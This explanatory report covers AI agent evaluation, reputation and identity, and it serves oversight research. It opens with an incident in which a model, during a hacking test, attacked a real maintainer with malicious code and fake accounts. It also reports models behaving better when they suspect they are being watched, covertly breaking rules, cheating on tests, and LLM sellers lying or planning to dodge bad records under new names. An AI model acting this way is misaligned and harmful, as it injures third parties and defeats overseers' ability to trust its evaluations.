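The most detailed recent evidence on how awareness affects behaviour comes from an accident during a hacking exercise in July 2026. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was its practice at the time, and had turned off the safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

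Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the system periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue. A simulator supplied the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers also asked the model whether attacking would harm anyone.

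With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even with 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues read its reasoning and think this may be partly because it more often noticed that someone might be testing its conduct. They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and again found that newer Anthropic models showed more of this awareness.

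Anthropic has another explanation. In a separate analysis of similar incidents, it found that biased reasoning, in which a model convinces itself that its plan is acceptable, had become less common across its released models over time. It suspects that changes in training were responsible, though it couldn't find a single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. Both this explanation and AISI's could be partly right, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents them as a disagreement.

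Comparing old models with new ones can't show whether awareness of being tested changes their behavior, because the new ones were both more aware and trained differently. A better test would vary a single model's awareness and keep everything else the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research did something like this in their 2025 work on o3. Special training had cut the share of test runs in which o3 secretly broke rules from 13% to 0.4%, but it had also made the model more likely to mention being tested. They found that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use. The same could well be true of Opus 5.5.

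Models tend to behave better when they think their conduct is being examined, but thinking that the target is imaginary seems to have the opposite effect and may make them more willing to attack. Mythos 5 repeatedly decided its target was imaginary for bad reasons. For instance, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. GPT-6 Astra showed so much awareness of being in a simulation that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replays. Yet AISI found that in other simulations the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Counting all remarks about tests or simulations together would hide the difference between these two kinds of awareness.

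None of this is evidence that models hide skill. Opus 5.5 may have hidden a willingness to attack, which would make it look better behaved but not weaker. Mythos 5 tried so hard to succeed on a test of hacking ability that it attacked a stranger, although high scores on such tests can lead to restrictions. In July AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Cheating usually raises a score, so models that wanted to look like poor hackers would have little reason to do it.

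### Other reasons for a low score

Even when a model scores below its ability, the evaluators may be responsible. They usually limit how much computing an agent can use on a task, and AISI found that raising the limit changed how capable models appeared, the difficulty of tasks they could solve, and how fast the field seemed to be improving. Evaluators also make mistakes. OpenAI (2026) had to revise GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original test wrongly.

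A refusal can look like a lack of skill if evaluators record only whether the model finished the task. Souly and colleagues found that the two older Claude models often refused to help with safety research. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused much less often. Counting refusals as failures would have overstated how much research skill the newer models had gained. Refusals are at least easy to find, because the model usually says it is refusing.

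A developer can also weaken a model on purpose. To an outside researcher, the answers that Anthropic secretly weakened in Claude Fable 5 would have looked like sandbagging. But the company chose to weaken them, and a model can't sandbag by following a rule it has no information about. Training can also weaken a model by accident. A model trained to answer cautiously about dangerous chemicals may also do badly on harmless chemistry questions that use the same words.

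Finally, a model may say it is taking a test without changing its behaviour. Mythos 5 often treated the maintainer as part of the exercise, but it attacked just as readily when he was described as real in the summary. Its remarks about simulation may have been excuses for something it was going to do anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. The same caution makes sense when measuring skill, because a model that mentions a test in its reasoning and then scores low may not have been sandbagging.

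Evaluators can best tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. If the score rises when the model gets more computing power, the original limit was probably too low. If it rises when evaluators hide the signs of a test, or remove a document describing the consequences of a high score, sandbagging becomes much more likely. Meinke and colleagues' result is convincing mainly because the problems were equally difficult in both versions and only the documents changed.

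### One test or a whole record

A bettor like Rufus Peabody, who may start a new account with weeks of bad bets, remembers what the bookmaker has seen and plans what it will see next. To manage its track record rather than just react to one test, a model would need to do something similar.

None of the experiments described here shows a model doing this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 responded to documents they had read during the same test, and Mythos 5 continued a single task from a summary. The sandbagging models in AISI's game behaved consistently from one question to the next, but people had trained them to.

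Most models would struggle to plan a record across tests, because each test starts with no memory of the earlier ones. A model could still produce a consistent record by following the same policy every time, such as never doing better than a good student on questions about viruses. But it would have to apply that policy to every test of the same skill, including ones that didn't look like tests. If it scored badly on a virology exam and then helped a real customer solve a hard virology problem, anyone who saw both results would have good reason to investigate.

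An agent that keeps notes between tasks could hide its skill more easily. It could record which tests it had taken and how well it had done, then match its next score to the earlier ones. In 2025 AISI warned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its methods might not catch this. A model that hid its skill just as patiently would be hard to catch with any single test. Evaluators could give the same new test to two copies of an agent, one with its notes and one without, and see whether the notes lower its score.

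## Can reputation discipline agents that can change their names?

An agent that wants to escape its past can manage its record one test or one customer at a time, or it can take a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) recounts a newspaper story about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group threw her out too, and she joined another, where she said she was dying of AIDS.

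An agent that sheds a bad reputation by changing its name is whitewashing. This works because each group can punish only the name it knows. The threat of a bad reputation fully deters only an agent with a persistent identity, meaning an identifier that stays with it over time and can't easily be replaced. Communities where names are easy to change can still deter misconduct, but only by treating strangers badly.

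### Newcomers who pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick imagine a large group whose members meet in random pairs, once per round. Each player either cooperates or cheats, and earns one of these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cheating raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, though everyone would be better off if nobody cheated. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up the moves made under a name in earlier rounds. But a player can take a new name at any time for free, and then nobody can tell that player from a newcomer.

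If names were permanent, agents could cooperate fully by cheating only those who had broken the rules in the previous round. This strategy fails when agents can change their names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with it.

The group can fix this by making newcomers pay their dues. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer has to cooperate while the established player cheats. The newcomer gets −1 instead of 1, so starting again under a new name costs 2. A player who cheats gains 1 now, and will still be around to pay that cost with probability 1 − α. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

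2(1 − α) ≥ 1

or α ≤ 1/2, which means that players stay for at least two rounds on average.

This calculation assumes that a player who starts again always meets an established player who cheats him. In the full model, newcomers sometimes meet each other and cooperate, so a player loses less by starting again, and Friedman and Resnick prove their result for α below 0.3. They also let established players cheat newcomers only some of the time, since cheating wastes value. If α is 0.1, players stay ten rounds on average, and cheating newcomers about 58% of the time is enough. The average player then earns about 0.5 less over a lifetime than the 10 he would earn under full cooperation.

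Online communities already had similar customs. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send his card first and risk getting nothing back.

### Why kinder rules fail

Dues seem unfair, because most newcomers have done nothing wrong. One alternative is for everybody to cooperate, even with newcomers, until somebody cheats, and then for everybody to cheat forever. A cheater can't escape this punishment by changing names, so nobody has a reason to cheat. But a single typing mistake, or one malicious player who enjoys the damage, would end cooperation permanently.

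A milder rule would impose dues on newcomers only in the round after somebody cheats. This could work well in a small group of careful players. But in a group of 1,000 who each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 passes without a mistake, so newcomers would owe dues in nearly every round.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than dues, where established players exploit newcomers. Established players have to earn enough more than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again under new names. The group can't create that gap only when it is needed, because one extra act of cheating is hard to detect among the mistakes. Dues create the gap with less waste than letting strangers build trust slowly with small stakes, since an established player gains 1 for every 2 that a newcomer loses.

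An entry fee could replace the dues. It makes a new name expensive, but the money goes to somebody else instead of being wasted, and established players can trust newcomers from the start. But people value money differently, so a fee high enough to stop rich players from cheating can keep poor players out. Suppose α is 0.1 and a dollar is worth one unit of payoff to poor players but only a hundredth of a unit to rich ones. The fee has to be at least $111 to stop the rich from cheating and starting again under new names. Poor players would not join at that price, because they can expect to gain only about $10 from a whole lifetime in the group.

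### What a private name costs

In this model, a record shows whether a player has cooperated, not how skilled the player is. But dues apply to anyone with a new name, whatever the reason for it. A poker professional who changes her screen name to escape the files her opponents keep on her looks the same as a cheat evading a ban. She could clear herself by showing the record under her old name, but she changed names to hide that record.

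With α at 0.1, a player loses 1.11 in payoff with each new name, slightly more than one round of cooperation yields. An honest player who changed names every ten rounds would lose about a tenth of his total payoff. The group can't reduce this loss for honest players, because cheats would claim the reduction too and would then gain by cheating.

How much a name change matters depends on whether anybody has to trust the agent. A trader who spreads her orders over several wallets loses little, because the exchange already holds her collateral. An AI agent that sells its work can't start again so easily under a new name if customers pay before they know whether the work is any good. The faster it earns trust under that name, the sooner it also attracts the same rivals as before.

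Friedman and Resnick mention another option, a bond that a player forfeits for misbehaving. An honest player who changes names could get the bond back, so it would tax privacy much less than dues do. But somebody has to decide who has misbehaved, and in 2001 they thought internet users would distrust any authority with that power. (They preferred certificates that would allow each person one anonymous name per community.)

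### When betrayal pays better than honesty

Every round in Friedman and Resnick's model has the same stakes. In most markets a good reputation brings in more business, which gives an agent more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out which effect is stronger. Their model uses these quantities:

- F is the level of the agent's reputation, from 0 to 1, and M is its maturity, meaning how much evidence stands behind it, also from 0 to 1.
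- v(F, M) is the business that customers entrust to the agent each period. It rises with both F and M, and it is zero if either is zero.
- f is the share of that business the agent earns as an honest fee, and θ is the larger share it could steal.
- β is what a dollar earned next period is worth to the agent today.
- κR is the cost of starting again after a betrayal.

The simplest case is one in which reputations change very slowly, so that an honest agent's business stays about the same from one period to the next. The agent compares

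honesty forever: f v / (1 − β)

one betrayal: θ v − κR, plus a little income under the new name

The agent's future fees and the amount it could steal today both grow with v. If f/(1 − β) is larger than θ, a dollar of regular business earns more in future fees than the agent could steal from it today, so a better reputation strengthens the case for honesty. If θ is larger, a better reputation makes betrayal more tempting.

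In one numerical case, f is 0.06, θ is 0.7 and β is 0.9. If the best possible reputation brings in $1,000 of business per period, a new name brings in $10, and starting again costs $50. The right-hand half of the table adds a stake, which is money the agent locks up and loses if it betrays a customer. The stake is 10% of the agent's business, and locking it up costs 3% of the stake each period.

| Business per period | Honest, no stake | Betray, no stake | Honest, 10% stake | Betray, 10% stake |
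|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $150 | $130 | $143 | $105 |
| $500 | $300 | $305 | $285 | $255 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 | $570 | $555 |

An agent without a stake earns more by staying honest until it attracts about $450 of business per period. Above that, it earns more by betraying its customers, so the agents that customers trust most have the most reason to rob them. A more patient agent, with a β of 0.95, would stay honest at every level of business, because every dollar of regular business would be worth $1.20 in future fees.

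The stake costs an honest agent a little and a dishonest one much more. In this example, a stake of about 8% is enough to keep even the best-known agent honest. But Gatta and colleagues assume that somebody always catches the betrayal and takes the stake. That may be realistic when an agent runs off with a payment, but it is much less so when the agent hides a flaw in the code it delivers. If the agent expected to lose its stake only half the time, the stake would have to be about 27%, because the agent would still pay to lock up the full amount.

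Stakes also have a drawback for customers. They make a good reputation less profitable, so an honest agent has less reason to spend money on doing the work well. Gatta and colleagues suggest making the stake only as large as needed to deter betrayal, and paying interest on it.

They also found that, other things being equal, betrayal is more tempting if the agent can keep its old name and part of its record afterwards. Forcing it to start again from nothing is a real punishment, and its severity depends on how long a new record takes to build and whether the agent has to build it honestly.

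### A registry full of invented reviewers

Friedman and Resnick assume that the public history of each name is true. An agent that can invent its history can avoid the dues. ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on public blockchains, shows how easy this can be. Each agent gets an identifier, a link to a file that describes its services, and a list of ratings. The owner can transfer the entry, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can add a rating.

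In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to May 13. They looked for Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
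| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are excluded | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that declared a service. More than half of the Ethereum entries had no link to a file. Reserving a name for later isn't dishonest, but the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are at work.

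The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets, since an exchange or a platform can fund wallets for many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also behaved like software, working through long lists of agents and giving them the same scores and labels. On BNB Smart Chain, 45 flagged wallets supplied 96% of the ratings.

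Some of these ratings may not have been meant to raise an agent's score. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, excluding the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

Faking a reputation is cheap because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and almost any number is valid as a rating. A single rating of 290 lifts an average of 70 across ten ratings to 90. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, twenty perfect ratings would do the same, for about 5 cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that one perfect score is enough.

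The standard's specification warns that plain averages are open to Sybil attacks, and leaves it to outside services to filter the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services had yet to appear. They also found that little money was at stake. On Base, the median agent in their payment data had received 70 cents. That is 259 times the cost of changing its score, but an attacker would still gain little by robbing such an agent, and the study doesn't establish that fake ratings have cost anyone money.

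At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Xiong and colleagues want the registry to require such evidence, replace the average with something like a median, and limit the influence of each funder. An owner could still pay their own agent from a second wallet, so proof of payment would help most if each payment also cost the owner money, such as through a platform fee.

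Fake ratings also undermine the case for small stakes. Suppose the agent in Gatta and colleagues' example could buy back its whole reputation for a few cents after each betrayal. It could then steal $700 every period instead of earning $60. An 8% stake would hardly deter it, and the stake would have to be about 66% of its business to do so.

### Language models with reputations to lose

These models assume that an agent works out what it would lose by a betrayal, which language models don't always do. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four older models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write product listings for competing merchants. In the simulated market, complaints lowered a merchant's rating, which reduced its sales. The models often invented features to win sales, even when instructed to be honest.

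Losing sales alone barely changed the merchants' behavior. They became more honest only when the researchers followed each drop in the rating with a short note telling the merchant to reconsider anything it had done that might have caused the drop. The note didn't mention honesty. In merchants that kept the lesson in memory, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Merchants without the memory went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered.

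Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants were protecting their sales rather than simply obeying. A general note given at the same moments had no effect, which fits that view. But no group received the specific note without also losing sales, so the note itself may have caused much of the effect.

As in Friedman and Resnick's model, mistakes hurt honest merchants, because even satisfied customers sometimes complain. Honest merchants lost 9% of their sales when the researchers penalised every complaint, but lost none when the penalty applied only to complaints above the normal rate.

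Newer models sometimes learn to keep their word when they meet the same partners again. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick into groups of five for ten rounds. Each agent announced what it would do, chose its action, and then rated its trust in the others. In a game where diners split the bill, every Claude agent broke its word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs at least 90% of the time in every round. In another game, where somebody had to volunteer for a burdensome task, GPT-5.2 became less reliable as the rounds went on.

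Breaking a promise can help the other players. The Llama agents, for example, nearly always said they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off. Shi and colleagues also had no comparison group that played with strangers or under changing names, so the Claude agents may have been protecting their reputations or may simply have learned how the game worked.

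*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whitewashing. GPT-4o agents acted as ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A seller made $4 on a good product, $1 on a poor one sold honestly, and $6 on a poor one sold as good. When the researchers questioned the sellers before they acted, 63% of the answers showed an intention to drop a bad record by coming back under a new identity. All the answers showed an intention to cheat near the end, when ratings would no longer matter.

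These were stated intentions, and asking a model about a trick may suggest the trick to it. The sellers also had nothing to gain from a new name, because the buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, whatever the seller's rating. Only about 13% of sales were fraudulent, whereas a seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers stake $8 on a claim that a product was good. A buyer who received a poor one could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. Honest sellers got their stakes back. A fraudulent sale with a stake earned $6 if unchallenged and lost $2 if challenged, so fraud stopped paying once buyers challenged more than a quarter of such sales. The share of fraudulent sales fell to about 3%, though the experiment had only five runs and the results varied a lot between them.

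Such a stake protects the buyer even if the seller has no record, so a skilled seller could use one to start again under a new name without first accepting bad treatment. But when the researchers told the sellers they were in a price war, fraud was about as common with stakes as without them.

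## Can overseers follow an agent without exposing it to rivals?

A stake can protect a customer from a seller with no record, but it doesn't identify the seller. If an agent crashes a hospital's booking system, someone has to find out who was running it and stop them from doing it again. An overseer here means anyone with that job, such as a regulator, an exchange, a website or a company that runs AI models. Overseers need to follow an agent from one action to the next, but so do rivals who want to copy it or play against it.

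### What an overseer has to connect

Some oversight works without identifying anyone. For example, a bank can refuse every payment above $10,000, whoever requests it. But four other oversight tasks depend on linking actions to an agent or its principal.

| Task | What the overseer has to connect |
|---|---|
| Tracing an incident | One action and the person or company responsible |
| Spotting repeated misconduct | Several actions by the same agent, perhaps under different names |
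| Enforcing a ban | A newcomer and somebody already banned |
| Limiting total activity | Everything one party is doing now, under all its names |

An agent could use a new name for every job and still be traceable if somebody kept a list of who was behind each name. Limits are harder to enforce. If an email service lets each agent send 1,000 messages a day, an operator who makes 50 copies of his agent can send 50,000 without any copy breaking the rule. To prevent this, the service has to add up the copies' messages as they are sent.

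The public doesn't need to see the links for any of these tasks.

### An identifier for each agent

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance and incident history. The ID would contain a unique string and facts such as the instance's past incidents, test results and system prompt. It could also list which instances created this one and which ones it created. If one agent started a hundred others to run an influence campaign, an investigator who caught one of them could trace it back to the first.

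Overseers can count incidents by session, by user, by model version, or across all versions. Counting by session can hide a bad record, because each new session starts with a clean one even if the same model has already caused hundreds of accidents.

Programs can already send a name with each request, but an attacker can copy it. A better ID has to resist three kinds of fraud: altering it in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can deal with the first two. Stopping the third requires tying the ID to what the agent produces.

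A detailed ID can also hurt the agent. An incident history showing that an agent is easy to trick would warn customers but also attract attackers. The 2024 proposal therefore allows different people to see different parts of the ID, and suggests that perhaps only government authorities should see the user's identity.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the principal, since an AI agent isn't a legal person and a court can't fine it. The paper proposes "identity binding", which means checking who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Licence plates work in a similar way, because other drivers can note the number but usually need the authorities to find the owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the link and release it for legal action, while a website would learn only that some real person was responsible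 for the agent.

### What stays the same when an agent is copied

A single tail number identifies a plane, but an AI agent is harder to identify because it can run as a thousand copies, and its operator can replace the model overnight or write a new system prompt. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to four things: the model, its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a responsible human.

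Overseers could identify an agent by its model, its behaviour, its key or the person responsible for it, but each has a weakness when used alone. The model can be identified by a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one number in the weights gives a completely different hash, so a banned operator could get a new one with a trivial edit. Every customer running the same model also has the same hash, so banning it would punish them all. Behaviour can change with the prompt, and two different models can look alike on a test, as the resellers' substitute for GPT-4o-mini did on science questions. A key, which is a secret number that its holder uses to sign messages, can survive every update, but the operator can give it to another agent. The responsible person stays the same through all these changes, but their name doesn't show which of their agents failed.

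Ramil and colleagues worry about operators who earn a good reputation with one model and then secretly switch to a worse one. Their framework would catch this by comparing the agent's behaviour with its declared model. It doesn't use secure hardware that could prove which program is running, so it can only detect a switch that noticeably changes the agent's behaviour.

Different parts of the record should probably be attached to different things. Bans and limits should follow the principal, because the principal can replace everything else. Evidence of skill should follow the exact combination of model, prompt and tools, and each update should get a new entry linked to the old one. An incident report should identify the session, the version and the principal, because investigators won't know at first which was at fault. Ten identical copies can reasonably share a track record, but they shouldn't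 each get a full allowance of emails.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, also bind together the user, the agent's code and an accountable identity. They would keep a separate reputation for each topic, so that an agent couldn't use trust earned by translating menus to manage somebody's savings. So far they have measured the overhead of the identity checks in a prototype and simulated the reputation system, but they haven't tested either among real operators with money to gain.

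### Standards and law

In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) still listed agent identity standards as a gap in August 2026. They point out that a company can set whatever rules it likes for its own agents, and several companies can agree on rules for a shared marketplace, but no central authority governs all the agents that meet on the open internet.

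Some of the technology for following an agent without exposing it to rivals already exists. The World Wide Web Consortium has a standard for identifiers that people can create from their own cryptographic keys, without a central registry. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers the more basic need to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. They may still not know which system it is, as Chan and colleagues noted in 2024. In the United States, a dispute over an agent that didn't identify itself has reached an appeals court.

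### Amazon and Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Browsers send websites a short label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the program. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) alleges that Perplexity disguised its Comet agent as Google's Chrome browser. He says Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. He argues that a shop has to recognise agents to manage security risks and restrict those that serve customers badly. For instance, he says Comet might miss the best price and didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon also says agents should respect a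 business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

Perplexity sees the assistant as belonging to the user. *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) quotes a blog post in which Perplexity accused Amazon of denying people's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". Perplexity later told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and show users advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

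Amazon has real security concerns, but it also has a commercial reason to keep shoppers on its own pages. It could use the same label to investigate a faulty agent or to shut out a competitor. Like a bookmaker, Amazon is both evaluator and opponent, so Perplexity can't identify its agent for oversight without also exposing it to a rival. Perplexity wanted to avoid being excluded for the kind of product it sells, and nothing in the case suggests that it was hiding an unusually good record.

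Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Perplexity replied that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On August 4 the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed and lifted the ban. Perplexity's servers analysed screenshots and sent back instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had argued for this result alongside the American Civil Liberties Union, welcomed it in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

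The court said it was not creating a general legal regime for AI agents, and it left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself either.

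Contract law may work better for Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn tried to use the hacking law to stop a company called hiQ from collecting public profiles, and failed. A court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles, and LinkedIn ended up with $500,000 and a permanent ban against hiQ.

An intermediary could settle part of the Amazon dispute by certifying that an accountable company is behind each shopping agent and giving Amazon the company's name only after an incident. Amazon could then trace fraud without being able to single out Comet beforehand. But Amazon also claims a right to refuse particular agents, which it can't do if it can't tell them apart. Somebody has to decide whether a shop has that right before engineers can decide what the label should reveal.

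### Who sees what, and when

The main designs differ in who gets the record and who can link an agent's names.

| Design | Who sees the record | When | Detail | Who can link the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone | At once | Every action | Everyone |
| Delayed publication | Everyone | Weeks or months later | Every action, or a summary | Everyone, eventually |
| Regulator-only access | The overseer | At once | Every action | The overseer |
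| One unlinkable name per setting | People in that setting | At once | Actions in that setting | Nobody |

Full publication with linked names supports all four oversight tasks and lets outsiders notice what the overseer misses. It also gives copiers and opponents the agent's full track record.

Delaying disclosure protects information that goes out of date, as when confidential filings protect a fund that is still buying. It gives less protection to a poker player who folds too often, because rivals can still use a three-month-old record if the player hasn't changed the habit. If the overseer has to wait too, they can't stop somebody from exceeding a limit today.

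If only regulators can see an agent's record, rivals can't study it, but the agent can't use it to win customers and the public can't check the regulators' work. If the agent instead uses a separate name in each marketplace, customers can judge it by its record there, and rivals elsewhere learn nothing. However, nobody can then add up its activity across marketplaces.

### A name that can't be traced or replaced

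Friedman and Resnick, who showed why communities make newcomers pay dues, also proposed a way to avoid them. Each person would get one certified name per "arena", such as an auction site or a group of support forums. An intermediary would issue the names without learning who had which. They explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. Alice writes her new name on a letter, puts it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real signature.
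2. The intermediary checks the signature and confirms that Alice hasn't already had a name for this arena. It doesn't open the envelope.
3. The intermediary signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
4. Alice takes out the signed letter and shows it to others in the arena as proof that her name is certified.

The digital version is called a blind signature. Real systems use enormous numbers, but in this small example we keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to a secret power, here 7. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, which gives back the original number.

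Alice wants a signature on the name 19. She picks a random number, 2, and cubes it to get 8. She multiplies 19 by 8 to get 152, which leaves a remainder of 20, and sends 20 to the intermediary. The intermediary raises 20 to the 7th power, which leaves 26, and returns 26. Alice divides 26 by her random number to get 13. This is a valid signature on her name because 13³ = 2,197, which leaves 19.

The intermediary has seen only 20 and 26, while everyone in the arena sees 19 and 13. The intermediary can't link the two pairs, because with a different random number, 20 could equally have disguised any of nineteen other names.

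The intermediary could still guess Alice's new name from timing. If it issues one certificate on Monday and a new name appears on Tuesday, the name is probably Alice's, so she should wait a random period before using the certificate. A cheat could also borrow a friend's real identity to get a second certificate, as some bettors borrow accounts.

If the arena bans Alice's name, she can't get another certified one. She could come back without a certificate, but people would have good reason to distrust her. This deters cheating without dues or entry fees. But it doesn't protect a skilled poker player from opponents at her usual site, who can keep adding to their files on her because she will only ever have one certified name there.

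A broad arena gives people more evidence and makes a ban hurt more, but it also links activities that a person may want to keep apart. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a seller of sex toys who also sells children's toys.

For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one certificate per principal. If it issued one per agent, an operator could get another by copying the agent. Blind certificates can enforce a ban, but they don't let anyone trace a certified name to its owner. To find out who had caused an accident, a court would need somebody to have kept a record linking the two.

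### Proving one fact at a time

Newer systems let people prove facts besides "this is my only name here". A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement that the holder keeps and shows when needed. An insurer might sign one stating that an agent's operator has $1 million of cover, and a marketplace could check the signature without contacting the insurer.

A credential may contain several facts, such as the operator's name, country and amount of cover. In one common design, the issuer hashes each fact together with a random number, so that nobody can guess the fact from its hash, and signs the list of hashes. The operator can then reveal only the amount of cover and its random number to the marketplace. The marketplace recalculates that hash and checks that it is in the signed list, without learning the other facts.

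This method, called selective disclosure, doesn't by itself stop two marketplaces from matching their records on the operator, because both see the same signed list. The operator can prevent this by getting a supply of different credentials and using each only once. The operator can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves to the marketplace that the operator holds a valid credential without revealing it.

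Cryptography can't make the statement in a credential true. For example, an operator may hold a genuine credential, signed by an auditor who tested one model, but now run a different model.

### Five trading agents under one supervisor

These methods work best together. Suppose a firm runs five trading agents with $2 million each. The exchange doesn't publish traders' names. The market supervisor sees every trade immediately and knows that all five agents belong to the firm, which may hold at most 10,000 contracts in total. The public sees only the five agents' combined result, 45 days after the end of each quarter.

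| Agent | Largest holding (contracts) | Profit for the quarter | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | $400,000 | 20% |
| 2 | 2,500 | $100,000 | 5% |
| 3 | 2,500 | $50,000 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | −$50,000 | −2.5% |
| 5 | 2,000 | −$100,000 | −5% |
| All five | 12,000 | $400,000 | 4% |

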